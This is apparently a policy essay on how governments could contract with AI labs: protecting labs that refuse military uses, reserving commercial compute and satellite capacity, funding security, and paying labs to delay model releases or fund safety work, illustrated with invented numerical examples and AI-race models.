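Still, low dependence helped Anthropic. It refused a demand at three days' notice, and its revenue kept growing afterwards, though this is an imperfect test because Lin's order suspended most of the measures within a month. A lab that earned half its revenue from the Pentagon would probably have signed before the deadline. A cap would protect labs against losing the contract, but they would need something else to protect their business with other customers.

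### Terms that would protect a refusal

A contract could run for a fixed term during which the government couldn't cancel it over a disagreement about how the lab's AI is used. Federal agencies normally keep the right to end a contract for convenience, paying for work already done but not the profit the supplier expected on the rest. If a dispute began eight months into a fixed two-year contract worth $100 million a year, the lab would still receive about $133 million over the remaining 16 months, and officials couldn't use the contract as leverage until it came up for renewal. This would be a modest benefit to a large lab, but it could determine whether a small one is able to refuse a use it objects to.

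If the Pentagon is to pay a lab despite disagreements, the contract needs to list clearly the uses that the lab may refuse to support. Otherwise, the lab could take the money and decline any work it found inconvenient. The contract could require payment as long as the lab delivers everything else. It could also bar the Pentagon from withholding payment because the lab publishes safety findings or criticises policy, provided the lab reveals nothing classified. In return, the lab could promise to leave the existing model in place for six months after a break with the Pentagon and help the military switch, much as Amodei offered to do. This would reduce the Pentagon's risk of losing the model during an operation.

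The Pentagon might reasonably object to paying a supplier that refuses part of the job, but it would know the refusals before signing. It could ask for a lower price, or choose another lab if a refused use is essential. Such terms would mainly prevent it from changing its mind partway through the contract and making the lab bear the cost.

None of this would protect the lab's other customers, because an agency probably can't sign away a national-security power that Congress gave it. Congress could instead change the law to require a judge or an independent board to approve any exclusion that reaches other companies' contracts, and to state that openly refusing a contract term is not in itself a supply-chain risk. Officials would need an exception for real emergencies. Section 4713 already lets them delay notice to the supplier when national security is urgently at stake, and Congress could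 make any emergency exclusion lapse after 30 days unless a judge renewed it.

Court review has to be quick to be useful. Judge Lin suspended the measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, before most customers had acted. The Washington court took 200 days to rule and left the exclusion in force throughout. By then, the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work elsewhere. If Anthropic wins a rehearing, it may regain the right to compete for that work, but the Pentagon would not be obliged to return the work to Anthropic.

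Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set the rules for military AI, so that neither a company nor a defence secretary decides them in a contract negotiation. Clear limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons might well have prevented this dispute. They would not cover every case, because a law can permit a task that a particular model can't yet perform safely. The lab that built the model will often know this first, and it would still need to be able to refuse.

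## Proposals to pay AI and computing firms for reserve capacity and security

Under its agreements with AI labs, the Pentagon buys the use of a model. Running a model on a wartime scale takes a great deal of computing power, and keeping foreign spies from stealing it takes better security than most labs have. Since 2021, several proposals have described how the government could get this computing power or security from private companies.

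### A reserve of commercial data centres

In August 2026 Andreas Theodoropoulos of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, proposed a Strategic Compute Reserve modelled on the airlines' reserve fleet. According to SCSP's (2026) summary, the Pentagon would negotiate access to commercial data centres in advance. The centres would be secured and certified in peacetime so that they could switch to classified work in a war.

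Theodoropoulos bases the case on the war with Iran. In its first 38 days, American forces used the Maven Smart System, software that uses AI to identify, rank and strike targets. Classified computing work grew 89 percent in a month. The amount of text AI models processed each day rose by 4,425 percent and peaked at 20 billion tokens. The Pentagon has asked for nearly $30 billion for AI infrastructure in fiscal 2027, but Theodoropoulos argues that a war with China would take far more computing power than the Pentagon plans to have.

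The increase was steep partly because it started from only about 440 million tokens a day. Even the peak was small by commercial standards. At the $50 per million tokens that Anthropic later charged for Fable 5's output, 20 billion tokens would cost $1 million, less than 1 percent of Anthropic's estimated daily revenue that June. Token counts leave out some computing-intensive work, such as retraining a model. Still, they suggest that the country had plenty of computing power but the military was short of computers secure enough for secret information.

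Current rules help to explain the shortage. Carroll (2026) writes in *The US military needs a commercial backup plan* that classified work has to run in dedicated facilities under government control, usually on military bases and staffed only by US citizens. Commercial data centres may employ foreign nationals and have weaker physical security. Carroll, a Space Force major, proposes letting the military use them in defined emergencies, with software that controls who can see the data and removes it afterwards. Google already protects sensitive but unclassified government data this way. Carroll admits that such software is not foolproof, but thinks the risk may be worth taking if it lets the military retrain a model in days instead of weeks.

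The choice between guards and software would affect the price. A data centre that relies on guards and cleared staff has to pay them every year, whether or not a war comes. Software would probably be cheaper to keep ready, but a flaw in it could expose secrets during a war.

In a May letter to congressional leaders, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked for "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, energy and operators under government control. Lehane compares this to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency store of oil, but does not give a price. As an example, Lehane cites Los Alamos National Laboratory, where researchers could run OpenAI's o3 model securely when it became available because the lab already had a suitable supercomputer. OpenAI has an interest in the proposal because it sells models that would run on the new machines.

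NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, published an earlier plan with a more peaceful purpose. Its *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) proposed a reserve that the government could activate in any national crisis. The plan drew on the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium of 2020, in which companies, universities and national laboratories donated computing time to scientists. Voluntary donations were enough for a few months of virus research, but they would be a weak basis for a wartime reserve, which might take a company's best machines for much longer.

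### The cost of reserving a machine that is always busy

AI chips lose most of their value within a few years, while oil can be stored underground for decades. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated that building a data centre with Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year over four years. Electricity added only about 5 percent. An idle chip therefore costs nearly as much as a busy one, so owners try to run them day and night.

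At those prices, a stockpile of 100,000 chips kept idle in case of war would cost about $1.1 billion a year, excluding staff. Carroll also objects that the government would compete with commercial buyers for scarce chips. Agencies could use the machines for everyday work, as Los Alamos does, but then they would have less spare capacity in a crisis.

Under the Strategic Compute Reserve, ordinary customers would pay for the chips until a war began. Under the retainer formula, the government would need to cover only the cost of staying ready and the owner's expected loss in a call-up. That loss is small for an airline with parked jets. It is larger for a data centre that always runs full, because a call-up would take capacity from paying customers, as it would for an airline in a strong market.

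Suppose a company pledges 100,000 chips and spends $10 million a year on keeping them ready. Each year there is a 5 percent chance that the government calls on the chips for 60 days. During a call, the company loses $20 of profit per chip per day even after the government's payments, or $120 million in all. It also permanently loses customers worth $400 million. Five percent of $520 million is $26 million, so the company would want a retainer of $36 million a year. A company with 100,000 spare chips would lose nothing in a call and could accept $10 million a year.

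In this invented example, the retainer is still about a thirtieth of the cost of the idle stockpile, but it depends heavily on how often the military would need the chips. If the military needed them one year in three, the retainer would rise to about $183 million. The military rarely has to activate the airline reserve because airlines usually volunteer. Data-centre owners with no spare chips would find it harder to volunteer.

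The owner could reduce the loss by first stopping work that can wait. A lab can pause training a new model and resume later from a saved copy without its customers noticing. But the lab would finish the model later and could lose its lead over competitors.

Labs rent much of their computing power, so the Pentagon might pay the retainer to a data centre's owner while a lab that rents from it loses the capacity. To address this, tenants could choose in advance between a full-price contract and a cheaper one that the military can interrupt, much as some factories pay less for electricity because the supplier may cut them off. Tenants who chose the cheaper contract would receive part of the retainer as a discount.

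The Pentagon might also try to pay reserve members in kind, by favouring them when it spends its $30 billion. But the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, expects America's biggest technology companies to spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in a single year. The largest cloud companies may not want the government's business enough to give up much for it, just as the big passenger airlines have little use for military charters.

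### The Space Force tries the airline model

The Space Force is already applying the airline model to another high-technology industry, commercial space. Since 2022 it has been building the Commercial Augmentation Space Reserve (CASR). Its purchasing arm, Space Systems Command, describes CASR as a set of voluntary, pre-negotiated agreements that guarantee extra commercial capacity in a crisis. The potential supply is large, since American companies own about eleven times as many satellites as the government, according to Nguyen's *The Case for CASR* (2025).

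A 2023 draft had three levels. In ordinary times, members would compete for normal government contracts. In a regional conflict, they would supply more at prices agreed beforehand. In a major war, the defence secretary or the president could give the government priority or exclusive use of what they had pledged, which might mean cutting off other customers. A 2024 version combined the first two levels.

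In return, the Space Force planned to prefer members when awarding peacetime contracts and to reserve some contracts for them. Members also receive intelligence about threats, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force’s Commercial Reserve Fleet Moves Out of Pilot Phase*. The 2023 draft calls the Defense Production Act a "backstop", so the government could compel firms if necessary, as with the airlines.

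The payments have been very small so far. In March 2025 four companies received 90-day contracts worth $1.1 million in total, and an official told Breaking Defense (2025) that with more funds "we could have done more". For 2026 the Space Force requested $7.5 million to pay up to ten companies, or $750,000 each if split equally. In October 2026 it chose six companies for the reserve fleet (Albon, 2026): Anduril, Intrack, Slingshot, LeoLabs, EOS from Australia and Northstar from Canada. A November 2024 news report, which Nguyen cites, had described a plan for 20 contracts by 2026.

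Officials said they chose companies that military operators already trust and would turn to in an emergency. That is sensible for a first group, but these companies might well have helped without a reserve contract, so it is hard to tell how much help the contracts add. The contracts should at least save time, because nobody will have to negotiate prices during a crisis.

The Space Force seems to have learned to test what it buys. DefenseScoop's *Space Force advances towards operationalizing commercial reserve fleet in 2026* describes a two-day wargame during the pilot and plans for a live demonstration of about three days to find the limits of companies' capacity. One wargame scenario used data from the 2024 break-up of a communications satellite into at least 20 pieces, according to Space Systems Command.

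All six companies track objects in orbit, which is probably the easiest service to put in a reserve. A company can often sell the same tracking data to the military and to its other customers, so a surge in military demand needn't displace anyone. But bandwidth that the military takes on a communications satellite is no longer available to other users, such as shipping lines. In April 2025 the head of the programme office hoped to sign communications contracts within six months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Awards First Commercial Reserve Contracts*. By January 2026 a new director, Colonel Tim Trimailo, had told reporters that satellite communications was "more complicated" than the office had first thought.

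The Commercial Augmentation Space Reserve (CASR) shows that the Space Force can sign reserve contracts when companies give up little, as with tracking data. It hasn't yet shown that a few hundred thousand dollars and preference when bidding for other contracts would persuade a company to turn away paying customers, as reserving bandwidth could require. Computing power is much more like bandwidth than tracking data in this respect.

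The legal problems are also harder in space than in the air. Existing laws let the government insure airlines and shipowners against war damage, but the Space Force was still studying whether satellite companies need the same protection. In April 2025, de Selding's *US Space Force Commercial Augmentation Space Reserve* identified compensation for such losses as a major challenge, and the Space Force has left it for a later phase. Nguyen adds that joining the reserve makes a company's satellites and ground stations, and conceivably its offices, more likely to become lawful military targets.

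Data centres would face the same danger. Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the Middle East at the start of the 2026 war (Ma, 2026, *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war*). A data centre in Virginia is much harder to reach with a missile, but not with a cyberattack. An attack on a reserve data centre could also harm a hospital that stored its records there. The owner would want insurance against these risks, or a higher retainer.

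### Special Compute Zones

IFP's 2025 proposal is mainly about protecting AI technology from theft. It would create "Special Compute Zones" where companies could quickly build clusters of AI chips that use at least 5 gigawatts, the output of several nuclear power plants. The government would speed up permits and help finance new power stations. In return, labs and computing firms would have to protect their most important technology against hackers working for foreign states.

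IFP argues that a market failure leads labs to spend too little on security good enough to stop China's best hackers. Labs earn more when they get ahead of their rivals, and this security costs money and slows research, so a lab that pays for it alone risks falling behind. Much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on the public rather than on the lab.

An invented example shows how the race between labs affects their choice of security. Two equal labs each earn $10 billion a year before security costs and thefts. Strong security costs a lab $1 billion a year, and if only one lab adopts it, that lab loses another $2 billion of profit to its faster rival. Weak security leads to thefts that cost a lab $0.5 billion a year on average. The table gives the first lab's yearly profit in billions of dollars.

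| | Rival has weak security | Rival has strong security |
|---|---|---|
| First lab has weak security | 9.5 | 11.5 |
| First lab has strong security | 7 | 9 |

The first lab earns $2.5 billion more with weak security, whatever its rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both choose weak security. If the government offered each lab help with energy worth more than $2.5 billion a year, on condition that it had strong security, both would switch to strong security.

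Help with energy could plausibly be worth that much. Based on IFP's figures, a lab that waited three months for electricity to run a million chips would lose about $2.8 billion in depreciation alone. Waits can be much longer. IFP reported that a new transmission line takes ten years on average, and that the largest maker of gas turbines had reportedly sold its output beyond 2030.

But a law requiring every lab to have strong security would also solve the problem in the table. Neither lab could overtake the other by skimping on security, so each would earn $9 billion, only $0.5 billion less than when both were careless, and taxpayers would pay nothing. If the race between American labs is the main obstacle to strong security, such a law looks cheaper than paying the labs.

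IFP gives two reasons to prefer a bargain to a strict rule. A strict rule at home might drive some data centres to the Gulf states, which offer cheap energy and huge investment funds. Labs also lack the expertise to stop the best state hackers and would need help from American intelligence agencies. These points justify offering help, but they don't rule out a legal minimum for security. A minimum would also cover labs that already have enough electricity and don't need the government's offer.

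Paying labs with faster access to energy could also undermine the security it is meant to buy. It lets every lab in a zone train bigger models sooner, which makes their models more tempting to steal. Security would have to improve at least as fast as the models to offset this.

A permit is valuable before construction, but a lab has to maintain its security for as long as it has something worth stealing. Once the power station is running, officials can't easily take back the months they saved the company. A loan that officials pay out in stages, or a lease with yearly security tests, would preserve the lab's incentive to stay secure. Either would also make the lab more dependent on the government, since a landlord that can close a 5-gigawatt data centre has far more power over a lab than a customer with a $200 million contract.

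The government has begun to offer some of this help without asking for the same security in return. IFP had urged it to use the Defense Production Act, and two of President Trump's April 2026 determinations under the act covered power grids and large energy projects (Sofi 2026, *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout*). But none of the awards announced by October went to an AI lab.

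In November the Army offered private developers long-term leases for data centres at nine bases. It will only consider projects that include their own power generation, according to Wilkins (2026) in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* that developers must also be able to power the base for 14 days if the public grid fails. This is payment in kind with a condition that officials can easily check, but the Army gets electricity in return for its land. A fence and armed guards would help prevent physical break-ins, but most of the theft that IFP worries about would happen over the network.

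### Paying for computing, security or restraint

The proposals ask companies for different things, and some of these are much easier to check than others.

| Proposal | Who is paid | For what | Form of payment | Main check | Commercial use displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Compute Reserve | Data-centre owners | Computing power in a war | Access terms agreed in advance | Certification in peacetime | Customers' work or the training of new models |
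| OpenAI's strategic compute | Suppliers of chips, energy and data centres | Machines for government use | Public spending | The government controls the machines | Private use of the same chips |
| Commercial Augmentation Space Reserve | Space companies | Extra services in a crisis | Small contracts, preference for other work, threat intelligence | Wargames and a live demonstration | Little so far |
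| Special Compute Zones | Labs and computing firms | Protection against state hackers | Faster permits and help with finance | Government security requirements | Staff time and some research |

Reserve computing power is the easiest commitment to check, as long as officials test it by calling on it without warning. Certification alone would be a weak test, because a certified data centre could still take three weeks to clear customers' work off its machines when its contract promised three days. The Pentagon could hold a drill once a year and pay part of the retainer only if the centre passed. It should also compensate customers for lost time, or owners will lobby for easy drills.

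Security is harder to check, because even if hired hackers fail to break in, a better team might succeed. Under Carroll's proposal, the military would also have to confirm that no secrets remained on machines it had just returned to commercial customers.

None of the four proposals pays a lab for restraint, such as delaying the release of a dangerous model. The closest measure is the "denial of service" order that the Space Force has discussed for CASR, which would require a satellite company to stop selling to certain customers or regions during a long conflict. Some companies object that this could affect contracts they have already signed. Those contracts would help to set a price for the restraint, but a lab usually has no such contracts for an unreleased model.

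Payments for security could still make restraint more useful. A lab that holds back a dangerous model has to keep the weights safe during the delay, because a thief who copies them can use the model long before the public sees it. If the government wants a lab to wait six months, it has good reason to help guard the weights during that time, whether or not it compensates the lab for lost sales.

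## How payment would change release dates and safety spending

A government that pays a lab to hold back a model wants the lab to wait longer than it otherwise would. Even a large payment can fail to achieve this. The added delay depends on what the lab earns by waiting one more week and on how long it would have waited anyway.

### One lab chooses a release date

Suppose a lab has finished training a model and can test it for any number of weeks before release. The figures here are invented. The first week of testing is worth $40 million to the lab, because its testers find the worst faults first, and those faults could lead to lawsuits, lost customers or a government ban. Each further week is worth half as much as the one before. Each week of delay costs the lab $15 million in profit. The lab keeps testing as long as the next week is worth more than it costs, so it releases the model after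 two weeks.

If the government gives this lab $50 million regardless of when it releases its model, the lab still waits two weeks, because a third week would still cost $15 million and bring in only $10 million. A lump sum could help a lab so short of cash that it has to launch a model to pay its staff. Anthropic is not in that position. It raised $81 billion by selling shares in November 2026, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

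A payment of $8 million for each week of delay lowers the lab's cost of waiting to $7 million a week, so the lab waits a third week but not a fourth. The government pays $24 million for the three weeks but gains only one extra week of delay, because the lab would have waited two weeks without payment.

Now suppose a competitor that receives no payment is about to release a similar model. The lab will lose more customers if it is late, so the cost of waiting rises to $25 million a week. The lab waits one week without payment and two weeks with it. The table shows the lab's net gain or loss from each week of waiting, in millions of dollars.

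| Week | Value of testing | No payment | $8 million a week | Rival, no payment | Rival, $8 million a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | +25 | +33 | +15 | +23 |
| Second | 20 | +5 | +13 | −5 | +3 |
| Third | 10 | −5 | +3 | −15 | −7 |
| Fourth | 5 | −10 | −2 | −20 | −12 |
| Weeks the lab waits | | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Cost to the government | | 0 | 24 | 0 | 16 |

With a rival, the payment only restores the two weeks that the lab would have chosen if it had the market to itself.

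Most of the $24 million in the first case moves from taxpayers to the lab's shareholders, so that part is not a loss to the country. The cost to the country of the third week is the lab's $5 million net loss, plus whatever customers lose by getting the model later. If another week of testing spares the public more harm than that, the delay is worthwhile, though the government may have been able to get it while paying less.

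The payment could also be too high. At $16 million a week, the lab would make money by waiting even after its testers had run out of things to test, and would release the model only when the payments stopped. Any weekly payment therefore needs a limit on the number of weeks.

### What officials can't see

If the government paid only for the third week, it would spend $8 million instead of $24 million, and the lab would still wait three weeks. But officials would have to know that the lab had already planned to wait two weeks, and the lab could gain $16 million by telling them it is ready to release today.

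Officials could instead use the lab's typical delay between finishing training and releasing a model. If that delay was usually two weeks, they could start paying in the third week. This works best the first time. Afterwards, a lab that waits longer than usual increases its typical delay and earns less next time, and a lab could rush out a minor update to reduce it.

Outside evaluators working inside the lab might be a better source. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that every frontier lab give such evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as some banks have government supervisors working in their offices. Anthropic has since begun to do this. The evaluators would see test schedules and launch plans as the lab made them, and could probably tell a real release date from one invented for a negotiation. But if a payment of millions of dollars depended on their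 report, employees might become more careful about what they let the evaluators see.

Payment could also affect which models a lab builds. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a lab can train either a cautious model or a riskier one. The cautious model would earn $200 million, and nobody would object to its release. The riskier model would earn $260 million, but there is a 50% chance that the government would block it. Without compensation, the riskier model is worth $130 million on average, so the lab builds the cautious one. If the government repays all the profit lost when it blocks a model, the riskier model is worth $260 million either way, so the lab builds that one instead.

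In this example the lab switches once compensation exceeds about 54 percent of the lost profit. Insurers deal with the same problem by making customers bear part of each loss, and the government could do the same with labs. It could also refuse to pay for dangers the lab could have foreseen. That would be fair but hard to apply, because a lab often can't predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

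### Restraint that nobody paid for

Labs already hold back somewhat without payment. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January. It plans to use the time to better protect the models' weights and improve their alignment, meaning how reliably they act as people intend (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers for detecting misuse. Dozens of technical staff have moved from capability research to safety and security, and more than 100 others are following.

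The delay could cost Anthropic up to $600 million in profit if it lasted six weeks, though the true figure is probably well below this. OpenAI's staggered release of GPT-5.6 suggested that a leading lab loses at most about $100 million in profit for each week that a new model is late. If the government had offered Anthropic $10 million a week in October to wait, the government would have spent $60 million on a delay that it got for free.

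However, only Anthropic knows how firm the November date was. Companies postpone training for many reasons, such as late deliveries of chips. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei said that no safety incident caused the delay and that Anthropic had used it to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. This suggests the company used the time well, but not that it would otherwise have started training in November.

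AI labs may be showing more restraint than outsiders can see. Axios reported on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. It also reported that both companies were withholding models far more powerful than any they sold. Their staff seem to be one source of this caution. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement on pacing the frontier, which *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites.

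A lab can still use a model it doesn't sell, for example to write code and run experiments for the model's successor, so it gives up less by not releasing the model than it appears to. A government that paid labs for each month a dangerous model stayed off the market might be paying them while they used it to build a more dangerous one. To prevent this, the government would have to pay labs to limit internal use as well as sales.

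Anthropic has made one small commitment of this kind. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every lab to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly short. If an AI that nobody can control is six model generations away, six such waits would delay it by only 84 days.

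Anthropic will wait 14 days without being paid, so paying for those days would be a waste. Its chief executive thinks the wait should be at least 60 days. Payment might therefore achieve something for roughly the other 46 days or more, which would have to be secured by a payment or a rule.

Paying for the first 14 days might even do harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies often become interested in the practice too. If this is right, restraint gives a lab some advantage in recruiting and reputation. A lab would find it harder to impress anybody by waiting if the government had paid it to wait.

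### Three ways to pay for safety work

The government might instead pay for what a lab does with its time, by reimbursing safety work, paying when the lab passes tests, or offering prizes.

Reimbursement suits research whose outcome nobody can promise, such as Moderna's work on its vaccine. But much of the money can go to work that a lab had already planned. Suppose a lab plans to spend $50 million on safety research, and the government offers to repay half of its spending. If the lab raises its spending to $70 million, the government pays $35 million for $20 million of extra research. If the government instead repaid half of only the spending above $50 million, it would pay $10 million and the lab would have the same reason to expand, but the lab would also have a reason to understate its original plan.

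A lab paid for safety spending could also relabel other work as safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that outsiders can detect and count computing power fairly easily, but have more trouble telling safety research from capability research. Some projects are both. For example, making a model follow instructions more reliably probably makes it safer and certainly makes it easier to sell.

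If the government pays a lab for passing tests, it doesn't need to audit the lab's spending. But a test covers only part of what makes a model safe. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They considered a worker whose tasks compete for attention and an employer who can measure only some of those tasks. A strong reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. If the unmeasured work matters enough, the employer may do best to pay a flat salary, with no bonus even for the tasks it can measure. This result assumes the worker is willing to do a reasonable job without a bonus.

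An invented example of a lab with 100 safety researchers shows how large the effect can be. Some work on a measured danger, such as whether the model helps with biological weapons, and the rest look for dangers nobody has a test for. Each group's protection equals the square root of its size, so each added researcher contributes less, because the first few find the easiest problems. The lab cares equally about both kinds of danger, so it puts 50 people on each, for a total protection of about 14.1.

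Then the government starts paying for test results, which makes progress on the measured danger worth three times as much to the lab. The lab now does best by assigning 90 researchers to the measured danger and 10 to the others. Protection against the measured danger rises by 34 percent, so the payment looks like a success, but total protection falls to about 12.6 because the lab has neglected the other dangers. The lab would need 125 researchers instead of 100 to restore total protection to its earlier level.

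Holmström and Milgrom also suggested giving measured and unmeasured tasks to different people. For AI, the government could pay a lab for its test results and pay an independent group a flat fee to look for dangers the tests don't cover. Someone would still have to check that the group was working, since a flat fee gave Emergent no incentive to fix its vaccine plant.

A prize goes to whoever first solves a stated problem, such as detecting when a model is deceiving its users. Taxpayers pay nothing if everybody fails, and universities and small companies can compete with the labs. If the winner has to publish the method, every lab can use it. The government is also less likely to pay for work that would have happened anyway, because a lab has little commercial reason to solve a safety problem for its competitors.

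A prize's sponsor has to describe success in advance, however, and for many safety problems nobody can do that yet. Competitors may also keep partial results secret until they can claim the money. Prizes therefore seem best for narrow technical problems, and reimbursement for open-ended research. Payment for passing tests needs the most caution and is probably safest when the reward is small and the government keeps changing the tests.

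### Rewards and penalties in models of an AI race

In the single-lab example, the rival's behaviour is fixed. Several researchers have modelled a race in which each lab's speed depends on what the others do.

*To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han and colleagues, presents one of the simpler models. Firms compete for a large prize, and each chooses safe or unsafe development. An unsafe firm moves faster but may suffer a disaster that wipes out its winnings. Firms tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

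Suppose the prize is much larger than the firms' other earnings, and unsafe firms are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. Two unsafe firms would reach prizes 1.5 times as often as two safe firms but lose them whenever disaster strikes, so both would earn more by being safe if the chance of disaster is above 33 percent. An unsafe firm always beats a safe one to the prize, however, so unsafe development spreads whenever the chance of disaster is below about 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, all the firms would benefit from a rule or payment that made them safe. Below 33 percent, forcing them to be safe would reduce their earnings.

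These thresholds count only losses to the firms. If a disaster also hurts the public, safety becomes worthwhile at a much lower risk than 33 percent.

*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments Through Negative and Positive Incentives* (Han et al., 2021) compared penalties that slow unsafe firms with rewards that speed up safe ones. It found that penalties could make firms safer but also held back useful innovation when the danger was low, a problem that rewards avoided. This favors payment, but it assumes that a fast, careful firm is as safe as a slow, careful one. If speed itself is dangerous because safety research needs time to catch up, a reward that makes labs faster could undo its own benefit.

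The competitors may also respond differently from one another. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that losing players are the ones likely to take risks. If a government paid only the leading lab to wait, that lab could fall behind, and it would then be most tempted to cut corners.

### How strong the pressure to race might be

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, 2026) models a race in which firms choose once how to divide their resources between speed and safety. According to Gan's summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the industry in this model puts more into speed when the same total resources are spread over more firms.

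In Gan's own model, moving faster raises the risk of catastrophe. The model covers the period from an AI that can automate the work of machine-learning engineers to one that surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes 5 percent of its computing power to safety research and decides how much of the rest to use to make its models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. A lab that goes faster has a better chance of winning the market but bears only part of the extra risk.

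| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | about 28 months | 53% |
| One common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| One common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the competition so that three labs would race at that speed. These numbers are therefore not forecasts. In the last row, labs also almost stop capability research for more than five years, which is hard to imagine. The comparison between the rows is more useful. A common rule that delays everyone by a year removes over a third of the danger, while one lab that slows down alone achieves much less, because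 its rivals slow down less than it does.

The model contains no payments, but its figures give a rough idea of how large they would have to be. Finishing a month earlier raises the value of a lab's expected winnings by about 2.75 percent, of which 0.25 points come from getting the money sooner and 2.5 from a better chance of beating the other labs. To make a lab choose the slow pace in the last row, the government would have to offset nearly all of that gain. For a lab worth $1 trillion, that is about $27 billion a month. A shorter delay would cost less, but while labs are competing for a prize this large, a few million dollars a week would hardly affect their speed.

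In the same model, paying for safety research would help less than its sponsors might hope. If every lab had to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. The labs would respond to the extra protection by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing power. In a separate test, Gan made safety research a quarter more productive. The risk would have fallen by 12 percentage points if the labs had kept the same speed, but they sped up and it fell by only 9.

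### Who gives up the computing power

In the paper on allocating computing power, Gan asks whether a lab that does more safety research should take the computing power for it from customers or from capability research. If the lab takes it from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates, but customers get less service in the meantime. If it takes it from capability research, progress slows and safety researchers have more time, but customers wait longer for better models.

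The paper considers a regulator who wants to reduce the danger but can cut service to customers only by a limited amount and delay any capability by at most a year. The lab starts with 50 percent of its computing power in capability research, 5 percent in safety and 45 percent serving customers. The best source of extra computing power for safety depends on what happens to the computing power that capability research no longer needs at the end of the period. If customers would then get more than 63.5 percent of the total, they benefit enough from the research finishing early that the extra computing power should come from their share. If they would get less, some should come from capability research too.

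Taking the computing power from customers, mostly early in the period, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. If the chance starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14. But capability research can be the better source for a lab that already spends more than about 64 percent of its computing power on research. This may well be true of one frontier lab, whose 2026 accounts show at least 73 percent of its computing spending going to uses other than serving paying customers.

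The paper models one regulated lab and represents its rivals only through a one-year limit on delay. A lab in a real race would probably protect its capability research whether or not that was the best choice, because that research keeps it ahead. If the government only reimbursed the lab for computing power used on safety, the lab could buy more chips or serve its customers a little more slowly, and still develop new models as fast as before. A government that wants slower development has to require it in the contract.

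### One rule for every lab

The hypothetical lab in the first example lost $15 million for each week it waited. Suppose $9 million of this was business that went to competitors, and $6 million was lost because all its customers had to wait. If a rule makes every lab wait, the lab no longer loses the $9 million to competitors, so waiting costs it only $6 million a week. The third week of testing is worth $10 million, so the lab is better off under a three-week rule than it was when it waited two weeks alone. The government pays only for enforcement, whereas paying two such labs $8 million a week for three weeks would have cost it $48 million.

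This is close to Amodei's argument that labs could slow down together without giving up their commercial advantage. He adds that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law makes rivals wary of agreeing to hold back a product. Legal protection might therefore be a useful payment in kind that would cost the government little. The Defense Production Act's voluntary agreements already offer some protection, although it isn't clear they could cover an agreement to slow down.

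The labs' leaders have proposed several rules. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, called for compulsory outside testing of every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block any model that failed. His November proposal adds the longer waiting period, which a government agency could extend. Ortutay reports that he would also block models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

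Under the waiting period, a lab could sell its new model to customers while it waited to use the model in its own research, so it would lose much less revenue than under a ban on sales and have a weaker claim to compensation. But the waiting period would be harder to enforce, because officials can see a product launch from outside but not what a lab's researchers do with a model. Enforcement would probably require evaluators inside the labs.

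OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a weaker rule. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. It could recommend changes but could not block a model. If it missed its deadline, the lab could release the model without penalty. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, observes that the rule would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with every release.

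A rule can also leave a lab's wait unchanged. If CAISI's evaluation took two weeks, the invented lab would wait as long as before. The rule would affect only labs in a hurry, which are arguably the ones that matter most, such as the lab that faced a rival and would have waited only one week.

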